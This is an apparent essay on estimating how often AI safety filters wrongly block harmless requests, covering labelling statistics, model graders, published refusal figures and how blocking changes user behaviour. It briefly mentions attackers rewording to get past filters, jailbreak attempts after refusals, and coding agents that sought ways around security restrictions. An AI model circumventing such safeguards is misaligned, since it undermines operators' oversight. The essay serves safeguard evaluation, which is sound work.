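The experts should label flags from the same log, since reviewers will do better on textbook cases than on real flags. The labels should also use the same unit as the count being corrected. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 paper on automated checks of customer-service transactions, points out that an error rate for whole patterns of failure can't correct a count of single conversational turns.

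### Several flags from one account

Reviewers may find it quicker to draw accounts at random and read all of each account's flags together. But flags from the same account tend to resemble each other, so 400 flags from 100 accounts, four from each, provide less information than 400 flags from 400 different accounts.

The design effect measures how much information is lost. With m flags per account and a correlation of r between the labels of two flags from the same account:

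design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With four flags per cluster and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The 400 reviews therefore give only as much precision as 400 ÷ 2.5 = 160 independent ones, and the interval widens from 81–88% to 79–90%.

Drawing single flags at random from the whole log mostly avoids the problem. If every account had four flags, only about one in five of the 400 drawn flags would share an account with another, and the design effect would be about 1.1 instead of 2.5. But the result describes only this month's 5,000 flags. If one developer's program caused 2,000 of them, next month's share of false positives could be quite different, however narrow the interval is.

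When accounts have very different numbers of flags, a cluster bootstrap is an easier way to estimate the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of reviews of scientific papers, used one together with the Rogan–Gladen correction. In each of 10,000 rounds, the study drew 82 papers at random with replacement, kept all the review pairs from each, drew new values for the two error rates, and recalculated the result. A filter operator would draw accounts instead of papers.

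### When there are no flags at all

A quiet shadow run also leaves uncertainty. The agent monitor that Wu tested ran for 26 days without a flag. If the chance of a flag on any one day is p, the chance of 26 clean days is (1 − p)²⁶. The largest p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/26) ≈ 11%

So 26 clean days are compatible with a flag roughly every nine days. For the 12 days after Wu turned the monitor on, the limit is 22%, and for the four sound outputs in the offline test it is 53%. For larger numbers of observations, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of observations. All of these limits depend on the observations being independent and conditions staying the same.

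The same limit applies to small categories of flags. If reviewers find no false positives among 30 flags about explosives, up to 10% of such flags could still be benign. An operator would need about 6,000 benign exchanges with no false positives to show that a filter's false positive rate is below 0.05%.

### Adding labels from a model

A language model can label all 5,000 flags in a few hours. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with a model at Pinterest cost less than a tenth as much as human review. But a model grader makes mistakes, and more labels don't remove them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) treated a model's predictions as true labels on several real datasets, and in every case the resulting confidence interval missed the true value.

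The method that gave the paper its name uses a small human sample to correct the model's labels. Suppose the model grader labels all 5,000 flags in the running example, and people also label 400 of them. The model labels 316 of those 400 benign (79%), while people label 340 benign (85%), so the model's figure is six percentage points too low. The model labels 78% of the other 4,600 flags benign, and adding the six points gives an estimate of 84%.

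The human sample has to be random for this to work. If it is, the estimate is right on average even when the grader is biased, because the correction measures the bias. What a poor grader costs is precision, since its errors vary a lot from flag to flag. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the grader counts. In the form that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives, with the example's numbers:

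estimate = λ × 78% + (85% − λ × 79%)

At λ = 0 this estimate is the human result alone, and at λ = 1 it is the simple correction above. The best λ depends on how closely the two sets of labels agree. If the grader labelled 308 of the 340 benign flags and 8 of the 60 harmful ones as benign, the best λ would be about 0.55.

| Method | Benign share | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 78% | ±1.1 points |
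| 400 human labels alone | 85% | ±3.5 points |
| Both, λ = 1 | 84% | ±3.3 points |
| Both, λ = 0.55 | 84.5% | ±2.7 points |

Using the grader's labels alone gives the smallest margin of error but the least accurate estimate. With the best λ, combining them with the 400 human labels is as informative as having about 690 human labels alone. This gain is useful but modest because the grader disagrees with people on one flag in ten. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels an operator needs. If the grader's labels are uninformative, the formulas reduce to the ordinary ones, and the grader saves no human work.

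The correction is only valid for the mix of flags it came from. Suppose that next month an attack campaign lowers the true benign share to 60%, and the operator reuses the old correction of six points. A grader with the same error rates would call 59.7% of flags benign, so the corrected estimate would be 65.7%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 60%, because it uses separate error rates for benign and harmful flags. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But it also fails if the new flags are harder to judge than the old ones, so having people label a new sample of flags each month is safer than reusing either correction.

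Using graders on unflagged traffic brings back the base-rate problem. In the running example, a grader that wrongly marked 1% of this traffic as harmful would produce about 100,000 false positives, when only 250 exchanges were actually harmful. Because there is so much unflagged traffic, a grader could still help by narrowing down what people need to read, but people would have to confirm the exchanges it marked and read a sample of those it didn't.

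### How often model graders are wrong

Recent audits of safety graders have found large errors, often toward calling safe responses unsafe. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, a 2026 study of AI agents with memory, a person checked the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 3.5. On responses written with memory, the grader wrongly called 112 of 678 safe ones unsafe and missed 2 of 177 unsafe ones. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, compared another grader with blind human labels on 500 responses and found 43 false alarms and 3 misses.

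All 43 false alarms in *SARSteer* occurred because the grader reacted to the topic, even though the model had clearly refused and then explained why the request was dangerous or offered a legitimate alternative. A shadow log is likely to contain many such exchanges, because a filter can also react to the topic. The grader would then count the filter's mistaken flags as correct. If the grader from *Remembering More, Risking More* judged the 5,000 flags with the same error rates, it would find about 3,560 false positives instead of 4,250.

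Other graders are too lenient. The grader in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 58 successful jailbreaks and raised 8 false alarms, even after the researchers had corrected the human labels. In *Catching One in Five*, the automated judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. Either grader would label too much harmful flagged content as benign and so overestimate the number of false positives. An operator can't assume a grader is too strict or too lenient before checking it against human labels.

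Errors in both directions can also partly cancel out. The grader in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false alarms and 16 misses, so its rate was off by only four percentage points even though 24 labels were wrong. A grader like this may be accurate enough for estimating a rate, but not for deciding which flags to use when retraining the filter.

A model grader's accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model graders were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. An operator with several policies should therefore measure the grader's accuracy separately for each. Labels from a second model are not a reliable check, because models often disagree with each other. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models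 label the same responses about drugs and weapons, each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of them.

Some results are much better. Sandoval and Topcu used GPT-5-Nano to apply a written policy, and it agreed with the existing human labels of two datasets at kappas of 0.84 and 0.77. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, a Gemini model agreed with one of the two annotators more closely (0.83) than the annotators agreed with each other (0.66). Several of the graders with poor results are older models, and newer ones may well do better. But these test sets include many easy cases, while a shadow log's flags are all items that a classifier has already marked as suspicious. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* oversampled disputed cases, and GPT-4o matched the human label on only 103 of its 132 clear items.

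A grader should also be independent of the filter. If both use the same underlying model, or the filter was trained on the grader's labels, they may mislabel the same exchanges, and the filter's measured precision will then be high even if it is often wrong. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its policies, and sends a random part of each day's sample to people.

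## What the published figures for AI filters measure

Anthropic's published refusal figures for its filters range from 0.03% of traffic to 44%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the company counted, which policy the filter applied and whose traffic it screened. Figures from different announcements are therefore not directly comparable, although Anthropic sometimes compares them.

### Nineteen extra refusals

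Sharma and colleagues drew 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, to find out how many requests their chemical-weapons filters would wrongly refuse. The sample included free and Pro users. With the filters on, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refused conversations on net.

The Wilson interval for 19 out of 5,000 runs from 0.24% to 0.59%, so the same filters could plausibly have added 12 to 30 refusals. This range is valid only if the filters could add refusals but not remove them. If the researchers generated new answers for the guarded test, the model might have refused some conversations in one test and answered them in the other, which would make the range wider.

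The 19 refusals also exclude conversations that the filters flagged but the model would have refused anyway. Suppose the unguarded model refused 150 of the 5,000 conversations, and the filters flagged 30, including 11 of those 150. The refusal rate would rise by 0.38 percentage points, but the flag rate would be 0.6%. A shadow log counts every flag, so the increase in refusals is too low to compare with its flag rate.

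Sharma and colleagues treat the increase as a rise in false positives but don't say whether anyone checked that the 19 conversations were harmless. The assumption that they were is fairly safe here, because if one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a sample of 5,000 would contain 0.5 harmful conversations on average. The assumption becomes riskier as the flag rate drops. In the running example, the harmful traffic that the filter catches makes up 0.0075% of all traffic. That traffic accounts for 2% of the flags at a flag rate of 0.38%, but 15% at a flag rate of 0.05%.

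The average also hides how much more often the filters stopped people who asked about chemistry.

| Test material | Result |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | Refusals rose by 0.38 points |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | Filters blocked 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that the model refused |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% false positives |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26% false positives |

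Of the 1,000 conversations in the WildChat test, the filters blocked 34 that the model would have answered. A language model had picked the conversations by topic, and a few of the 1,000 may have been harmful. The blocked GPQA questions are more clearly false positives, because they are exam questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the filters' limited understanding of advanced chemistry, and they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of them.

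False positive rates also depend on how much the policy covers. When the researchers applied the same methods to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together, they reported a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, more than four times the increase for chemical weapons alone.

### A month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic

The flag rate of 0.05% from the shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably has much less sampling error. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the number of exchanges, but if there were ten million and the flags were independent, the rate would vary by chance only from about 0.049% to 0.051%.

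The rate includes all flags, although Anthropic's summary says it covers only harmless queries. The summary would be correct only if someone had removed flags on harmful queries from the count, and the paper's appendices don't describe anyone labelling the flags.

It is also unclear whether the filter was blocking anything at the time. The main text describes a month-long shadow run. But according to a caption in the appendix, the refusal rates of all four systems in the paper come from the first week after deployment, and Anthropic's summary refers to one month of deployment. The main text is probably right about the final system, since it gives exact dates. The difference matters because blocked users may rephrase and try again.

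Cunningham and colleagues also found that the linear probe, the first stage of the final system, flagged a larger share of harmless scientific requests than the classifiers they compared it with. They give no number for this, and the second stage can overrule the probe. Still, scientists may again have been blocked more often than the average suggests.

The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, but not every company's escalation rate is comparable with that figure. OpenAI also uses two tiers, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first tier checks whether the content is about biology, while Anthropic's looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. A high escalation rate at OpenAI could just mean that many people ask about biology. Even the final flag rates would be comparable only if the companies counted the same unit and applied similar policies to similar traffic.

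### Choosing a baseline

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% figure as an 87% drop from the original system. The arithmetic is correct, but the two papers contain four other possible baselines.

| Baseline | Rate | The final system's 0.05% is |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 filters, CBRN policy | 1.74% | 97% lower |
| 2025 filters, chemical-weapons policy | 0.38% | 87% lower |
| Previous-generation system, rebuilt for the 2026 paper | 0.073% | 32% lower |
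| Exchange filter alone | 0.038% | 32% higher |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 0.036% | 39% higher |

The 87% reduction is calculated from two different kinds of measurement. The older figure, 0.38 percentage points, counts only refusals beyond the model's own, under a policy limited to chemical weapons. The newer figure, 0.05%, counts all flags, under a policy on CBRN weapons. Both differences should raise the newer figure, so the 87% could understate the improvement.

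The change of unit could have the opposite effect. The older figure is a share of conversations, and the newer one is a share of queries. Sharma and colleagues don't say how they scored conversations with several exchanges. If they counted a conversation as refused whenever the filters blocked any part of it, a filter that flags 0.05% of exchanges would stop 0.35% to 0.40% of conversations of seven or eight exchanges. The change of unit could then account for the entire 87% drop.

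The rebuilt system is a better baseline because Cunningham and colleagues report its rate in the same unit as the final system's. Its rate of 0.073% is far below 0.38%, even though it uses the older design with separate input and output filters. A stricter limit on refusals may explain part of the drop. In 2025, the filters could add up to 0.5 percentage points of refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues set the rebuilt system's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The new limit is a fifth of the old one, and the rate on live traffic is also about a fifth of the old rate. The match could be a coincidence, since the 2025 thresholds also had to meet limits on two other sets of prompts.

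The final system flags slightly more traffic than the two versions just before it. It needs about an eighth of the computing power of the two-stage system without a probe, and it did better in attack tests. These gains may well justify the extra flags, but the last round of changes didn't reduce refusals.

Even the 32% drop is uncertain. In the paper's attack tests, the four systems guarded three different Claude models. If their refusal rates also come from users of different models, differences in what those users asked could explain some of the gap between 0.073% and 0.050%. Anthropic could check by running the older filters in shadow mode on the same month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

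### From sessions to exchanges

Claude Fable 5 has much broader filters, which cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it said the filters trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

At first glance, 5% looks a hundred times worse than 0.05%. But a session can contain many exchanges, and a single flag is enough for it to count. If each of the n exchanges in a session has the same independent chance p of a flag, then:

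share of sessions with a flag = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 exchanges per session, 5% of sessions corresponds to p = 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26% of exchanges. The result depends heavily on session length.

| Exchanges per session | Exchange flag rate that gives 5% of sessions | Sessions flagged if the exchange flag rate is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.02% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.051% | 4.9% |

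At 20 exchanges per session, Fable 5's filters would flag exchanges at about five times the rate of the filter in the Sonnet 4.5 run. At 100 exchanges, which a long coding session could reach, the two rates would be almost the same. Anthropic's announcement doesn't define a session or give its typical length, so readers can't tell which row applies.

Real flags aren't independent. Someone working on a virology project will probably set off the filter repeatedly. If 5% of sessions contained five flagged exchanges out of 20, the exchange flag rate would be 1.25% instead of 0.26%. The fallback could limit this clustering by keeping the conversation on the weaker model.

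An average over all sessions also combines users with very different experiences. Suppose 4% of sessions involve biology and all of them trigger a fallback, while only 1% of other sessions do. The overall rate would be just under 5%, even though biologists could never finish a session on Fable 5.

The launch figure isn't a false positive rate, because many of the fallbacks on harmless questions resulted from Anthropic's deliberately broad policy on biology and chemistry, and the company didn't estimate how many fallbacks were mistakes.

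The figure appeared on launch day, so the "early data" behind it includes at most a few hours of general use. Early customers' requests may have differed from the public's. Anthropic later withdrew the model and brought it back with a new classifier. Anthropic says this classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the launch figure could be too low for the redeployed model.

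Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. Reviewers could label a random sample of fallbacks in that time, which would give a better estimate.

### Tests with harmless questions

Soon after the launch, users began posting examples of harmless requests that had triggered the filters. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* judged from such examples that the cybersecurity and biology filters "appear quite sensitive". Such examples can reveal a recurring kind of mistake, but they can't be used to estimate the false positive rate, because people rarely post about the requests that went through.

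Benchmarks have a known number of questions, so they give a rate. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected reports from several independent testers. Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, mostly in science. Another tester, Vals AI, had nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions refused. The fallback rate on the benchmark ProgramBench was 100%.

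These rates don't contradict the launch figure of under 5%. Test designers choose difficult technical questions, which are much rarer in ordinary conversations. The tests also use a different unit, counting each task separately however many a session contains. The results are more relevant to researchers whose daily work resembles the test questions.

A small independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The difference suggests that the blocks came from Fable 5's filters rather than from a general refusal by Claude models to discuss these subjects.

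| Subject | Blocked | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 80% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 48% to 89% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% to 20% |

With 15 questions per subject, the test can't distinguish a filter that never blocks computer security questions from one that blocks a sixth of them. The biology result is clear even with this small sample. The test counts the 15 biology blocks as false positives because the questions are harmless, but a reviewer who applied Anthropic's broad launch policy might count them as correct.

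The overall 36% is a poor guide to live traffic because it depends on which subjects the tester picked. If half the questions had been about computer security and the rest split as before, the total would have been much lower. An operator could make such a test more useful by weighting each subject by its share of real exchanges, but would still need evidence that users' questions resemble exam questions. The result also applies only to the filters as they were when tested, since Anthropic can change them without changing the model.

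### What an 85% cut in fallbacks implies

The main text of Anthropic's August 2026 announcement doesn't explain how the company measured the 85% drop in biology fallbacks. Anthropic could have tested both filters on the same live traffic, replayed stored conversations or used a set of test prompts. The announcement also gives no fallback rate before or after the change.

An 85% drop in one category can have a modest effect on the total. If 5% of sessions had fallen back before the update and biology had caused half of those fallbacks, the new total would be about 2.9%. If biology had caused only a fifth, the total would be about 4.2%.

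The percentage does imply an upper limit on the old filter's precision, given two assumptions. According to Anthropic, the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests. Suppose it catches every request the old filter caught that the new rules still forbid, and suppose the company tested both filters on the same traffic. Then every fallback that disappeared was on a request the new rules allow. Out of every 1,000 old fallbacks, at least 850 would have been unnecessary by the new standard, so the old filter's precision by that standard would have been at most 15%.

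If fallbacks fell by 85%, from 1,000 to 150, false positives might have fallen by more. Suppose 100 of the original 1,000 fallbacks were on forbidden requests and the new filter still catches all 100. False positives would then have dropped from 900 to 50, or about 94%. This calculation doesn't hold if the new filter misses forbidden requests that the old one caught, because some of the drop in fallbacks would then come from missed detections. To rule this out, reviewers would need to label a sample of requests that the old filter flagged and the new one allowed.

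Fallback rates can also drop because the users change. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later version, says that the safeguards still send many cybersecurity and biology queries to weaker models. Teams doing legitimate work in these fields can apply for adjusted safeguards. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 sessions fall back, and 2,000 of those fallbacks come from a group of researchers with 2,500 sessions. If the researchers move to adjusted safeguards and the operator leaves them out of the count, the rate drops from 5% to 3.1% (3,000 of 97,500), even though the standard filter hasn't improved.

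### A small share of traffic from a few organisations

The lowest figure is for different safeguards, which Anthropic designed to limit the use of Fable 5 for developing advanced language models. The company estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in a blog post by Willison, 2026). The estimate does not indicate how much of the affected traffic would be legitimate.

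At launch, these safeguards made answers less useful without the user's knowledge, for example by modifying the prompt, rather than causing a fallback. A count of fallbacks would therefore have left out these cases, and users couldn't report mistakes they couldn't see. Willison reported that Anthropic replaced the hidden measures with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 after widespread criticism. The company told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

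The share of requests affected at a single organisation could be much higher than 0.03%. If the affected organisations produced 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguards would interfere with 30% of their requests. If they produced 3% of all traffic, the share would be 1%.

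## How blocking changes the outcomes that the log predicted

Labelling can show which of a filter's logged flags were wrong, but not what users would have done if the filter had blocked those exchanges. Once the filter starts blocking, people reword their questions, programs resend their requests, and some users stop asking. The enforcement gap is the difference between the outcomes predicted from the shadow log and those that occur once the filter blocks. It has several causes, some of which offset others. Its size also depends on whether the operator counts exchanges, conversations or accounts.

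### Repeated flags and retries

In shadow mode, a conversation continues after a flag. If a student asks four harmless questions about nerve agents, the filter may flag all four, and the log will contain four false positives. With blocking on, the student might give up after the first block. For users who would give up, the log overstates the number of blocks that would occur.

Retries have the opposite effect because the filter may also flag a blocked user's reworded question. The shadow log contains no such retries, since users who weren't blocked had no reason to try again.

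Suppose the log contains 1,800 flags from 1,000 benign conversations, so 1,000 are the first in their conversation and 800 come later. Once the filter blocks, 60% of blocked users try again, and the filter flags half of the retries. Each block then leads to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 further blocks on average. The 1,000 first blocks lead to 300 more, those lead to 90, and so on. With r for the chance of a retry and q for the chance that the filter flags it:

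total blocks = first blocks ÷ (1 − r × q)

This gives 1,000 ÷ 0.7, or about 1,430 blocks, a fifth fewer than the log predicted.

Now suppose the conversations come from AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. Developers often set them to resend failed requests. If they retry after 95% of blocks and the filter flags 90% of the retries, the total is 1,000 ÷ 0.145, or about 6,900 blocks, nearly four times the number in the log.

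| | Shadow log | Enforcement, people | Enforcement, agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags or blocks | 1,800 | 1,430 | 6,900 |
| Conversations affected | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A retry eventually gets through | n/a | 430 | 655 |
| The user or agent gives up | n/a | 570 | 345 |

The agents run into almost five times as many blocks as the people, yet more of them get an answer. The number of blocks is therefore a poor measure of how many users a filter has failed. The formula also assumes that both probabilities stay the same from one retry to the next, and that nothing later in the conversation triggers the filter once a retry gets through. If later questions do trigger it, there will be more blocks than the formula predicts.

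Blocking can change a conversation only after its first flag, so the number of affected conversations stays at 1,000. Until that flag, the user has seen the same answers whether the filter blocks or only logs, so the filter receives the same text and makes the same decision.

Blocking the third exchange in a conversation changes the fourth. Statisticians call this interference between units, meaning that the treatment of one unit affects the outcome of another. Counting conversations instead of exchanges keeps this interference within a unit, where it can't change the total.

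Counting affected conversations works only if people retry in the same conversation. Some will open a new one. Anthropic also advises developers to reset a conversation's context automatically after a refusal, and the log may show that reset as a new conversation. If half of the 430 repeat blocks each happen in a new conversation, the number of affected conversations rises to about 1,215. The number of affected accounts stays the same, so an operator whose users often start over should count accounts.

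### How often people and programs retry

The 60% and 95% figures are invented. The best available measurements concern people whose requests were refused by the model itself, not by a filter. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of 15 models from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which was collected on a demo site where visitors could try different chatbots. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so it sometimes refuses a prompt that it answers in another conversation. Kireyev compared users who got a refusal with users who sent very similar prompts and got an answer, and checked whether they sent another message. The analysis adjusted for each prompt's content and its score from a moderation tool.

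Thirteen combinations of model and data source had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. People who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever answer they get, and adjusting for this made a large difference for some models. For Koala-13b, it reduced the gap from 21 points to 3.

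The effect also depends on the users. A refusal by the same version of GPT-4o caused a drop of 7.6 points in one sample of WildChat users and 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts. An operator therefore can't assume that its users will react like another company's.

Kireyev also had a language model sort the 3,046 messages that followed refusals. Of those that contained any text, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and 20% tried a jailbreak. But retrying was less common than these percentages suggest, because only about 14% of the 22,242 refused conversations continued at all. If the empty messages count as retries too, about 11% of refused conversations contained a retry. At that rate, if the filter flagged half of the retries, they would raise the total in the example from 1,000 first blocks to only about 1,060 blocks.

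Some users sent empty messages to make the chatbot try again. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, and in a spot check the model often then produced what it had just refused.

The true retry rate is probably higher than 11%, because the figure misses people who tried again in a new conversation. In the largest dataset, 93% of conversations came from IP addresses that appeared more than once, and users often resubmitted nearly identical prompts. The prompts were riskier than average, and many of the users were enthusiasts testing the models. A scientist may be more persistent when a filter wrongly blocks an ordinary question. Comparable figures for filter blocks on harmless requests are hard to find.

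The evidence on what happens when someone resends a blocked request comes from a few incidents that researchers ran into while studying something else. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests how well AI tools design interactive stories. Claude Fable 5 rejected four of its harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content" and rejected them again on several further attempts. Other refusals in the same tests went away when the researchers repeated the prompt or added that the content was fictitious.

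In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), OpenAI's input filter rejected four requests, and all four got a valid answer when the researchers retried them once. With only four retries, the true chance of a second rejection could still be as high as 53%. Anthropic tells developers that resending a refused request to the same model usually results in another refusal.

The chance of a block may also change over time. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a guessing game in which models received up to 1,024 encyclopedia entries in one prompt. The filter of the Chinese company Moonshot let one such prompt through twice and later blocked it ten times in a row. If each attempt had the same independent chance of a block, a set of two passes and ten blocks would have both passes first only once in 66 times. A formula with a constant q would describe this filter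 badly.

Automatic retries can make a narrow problem look like a broad one. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) ran agents on research questions and recorded 28 blocks by a content filter. All 28 blocks came from 21 attempts at two questions, and 23 of the blocks were on a single question about the lyrics of a song by the "King of Pop". Fifteen of the 21 attempts ended with a block, four succeeded on a later run, and two ended with a different error. An operator that treated the 28 blocks as independent evidence would greatly overestimate how many kinds of question its filter gets wrong.

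Agents also differ in how they react to being blocked. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks with and without security restrictions on network access, files and administrator rights. Under the strictest restrictions, every agent solved fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's solve rate fell by 7 percentage points and its cost rose by 167%, while Claude Sonnet 5's solve rate fell by 18 points and its cost rose by only 21%. Some agents retried, some looked for a way around the restriction, and others gave up. The comparison with content filters is loose, because a network restriction denies the same action every time and rewording doesn't help. But the results suggest that an operator shouldn't use one retry rate for all agents.

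Operators also influence how often people retry. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises users to try a narrower request, if the policies allow it, when an answer doesn't appear. Anthropic discourages some retries by charging for them. It bills refused biology requests even when the model has written nothing, but not refused cybersecurity requests. It says it bills only in categories where it measures few false positives. If the charge deters people, they will retry less often after a biology block than after a cybersecurity block, so a retry rate from one category won't apply to the other.

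### Flags on requests that would have failed anyway

The log also overstates how many answers the new filter would take away, because another filter or the model would have refused some of the flagged requests anyway. Suppose an older filter already stops 100 of the 1,000 benign conversations at the flagged request, and the model would refuse the request in another 150. If the new filter reads prompts before the model does, it will block the 900 conversations that the older filter doesn't stop, including the 150 in which the model would have refused. Only 750 users will lose an answer they would otherwise have had.

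The 150 users may still notice a change. A model that declines a request can explain why and suggest something else, and the conversation continues on the same model. A block might instead count towards a limit on the account or move the user to a weaker model, which could even answer the question.

The operator can't measure this overlap by counting API errors. Anthropic's API, for example, returns both a filter's refusals and the model's own as normal responses.

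### Delays and broken answers

A shadow filter has no deadline, because no one is waiting for its decision. An enforced filter has to decide before the user sees the text, and OpenAI warns that its extra checks can slow responses. If the filter misses its deadline, the system must either block the exchange or let it through unchecked.

In the running example of ten million exchanges, suppose the filter times out on 0.1% of them, or 10,000. If the system blocks these, it adds about 10,000 blocks to the 5,000 predicted from the log, nearly all of them on harmless exchanges. The false positive rate rises from 0.0425% to about 0.14%, even though the classifier has made no additional mistakes. If the system lets them through, there are no extra false positives, but some harmful exchanges escape the filter. Long exchanges are likely to take longest to check, so an attacker could try to cause a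 timeout by making an exchange long.

A slow filter can also cause retries. If a developer's program waits ten seconds for an answer and the check takes twelve, the program may send the request again. The filter then has more to check, which may slow it further.

Cutting an answer off partway can also make the outcome differ from what the log predicted. Anthropic tells developers to discard the incomplete text after a refusal, but a program that doesn't could save half a file of code as if it were finished. If a fallback model takes over, the result depends on how the program receives answers. The fallback model continues from what the first model wrote if the text arrives piece by piece, but starts again without seeing it if the program waits for the whole answer.

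The fallback model may also be overloaded, in which case Anthropic's API returns the refusal instead. A shadow run that tests the new filter but not the extra load on the fallback model won't reveal this, so an operator could promise users a weaker answer and then give them none during busy hours.

### One wrong flag, many affected answers

A fallback can continue after the request that triggered it, since a conversation in the Claude apps stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Suppose each of the 1,000 benign conversations has 20 exchanges, the first flag is equally likely to come at any of them, and no user switches back. The weaker model would give an average of 10.5 answers per conversation, or 10,500 in total.

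Blocking could produce as few as 1,000 fallbacks, compared with the 1,800 flags in the log, because once a fallback replaces the stronger model, that model can't trigger another. The log therefore overstates the number of fallbacks but greatly understates the number of answers they affect.

If a developer has set up fallbacks, Anthropic's API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour after a switch, to avoid paying for attempts that the filter would probably decline again. Anthropic describes this routing as best-effort, so the stronger model may still get some requests. An agent that divides its work among several subagents can get several refusals in one turn, and each subagent's calls need their own fallback.

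If a user switches back by hand while the original request is still in the conversation, the same safeguards may cause another fallback, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Editing that message often solves the problem. The fallback model has its own filters and may also block the request.

Some companies have restricted whole accounts. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it considered highly capable at cybersecurity, it used the weaker GPT-5.2 to handle traffic that looked like a cyber risk. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, developers whose accounts lost access to the newer model could regain it by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, which includes an identity check. OpenAI said it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases, because not everyone would want to join. Until then, a developer could lose the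 better model for unrelated coding too after a few wrong flags on legitimate security work.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may also temporarily revoke access to its later cybersecurity models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a customer attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. For example, if one person at a company with 200 users and no identifiers runs unusual but legitimate security tests, all 200 could lose access. Customers who need access before the seven-day restriction ends can contact support.

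Retries make such restrictions more likely. Suppose an operator restricts any account after five blocks, and each of the 1,000 benign conversations belongs to a different account. For people, each block has a 30% chance of leading to another, so about 0.8% of accounts (0.3⁴), or 8, would reach five blocks. For agents, that chance is 85.5%, so about 53% of accounts (0.855⁴), or over 530, would reach five. The operator would miss most of these if it tested the rule on the shadow log, where conversations average only 1.8 flags.

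### Users who leave and attackers who adapt

Some blocked users don't come back. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) collected accounts from people who had turned to chatbots for mental health support and been refused. Some later accepted that the machine was "trying to be safe". One switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, and others stopped using the system. Interviews like these show the range of reactions but not how common each one is.

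When legitimate users leave or avoid a topic, the false positive count falls. If a fifth of the 1,000 people with a wrongly flagged conversation stop asking about the subject, the next month will have about 800 such conversations. The filter appears to have improved by 20%, but it would still flag the same questions, and the missing users may be the ones it hurt most. True positives can also disappear from the data, as they did at Stripe, where a successful fraud model left its successor with too little fraud to learn from.

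Attackers are more likely to keep trying after a block. In Kireyev's data, 20% of messages sent after a refusal were jailbreak attempts, compared with 6.5% after an answer. In the first weeks of enforcement, such attempts could add many correct flags and raise the filter's precision. Later, some attackers will find wording that gets past the filter and others will give up, so correct flags will become rarer.

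In the running example, suppose the filter now catches 150 harmful exchanges, down from 750, and still flags 4,250 benign ones. Precision falls from 15% to about 3%, and the false positive rate hardly changes. The filter is working well if the missing attackers gave up, but not if they got past it, and the operator can't tell from the flags which happened.

### Performative prediction

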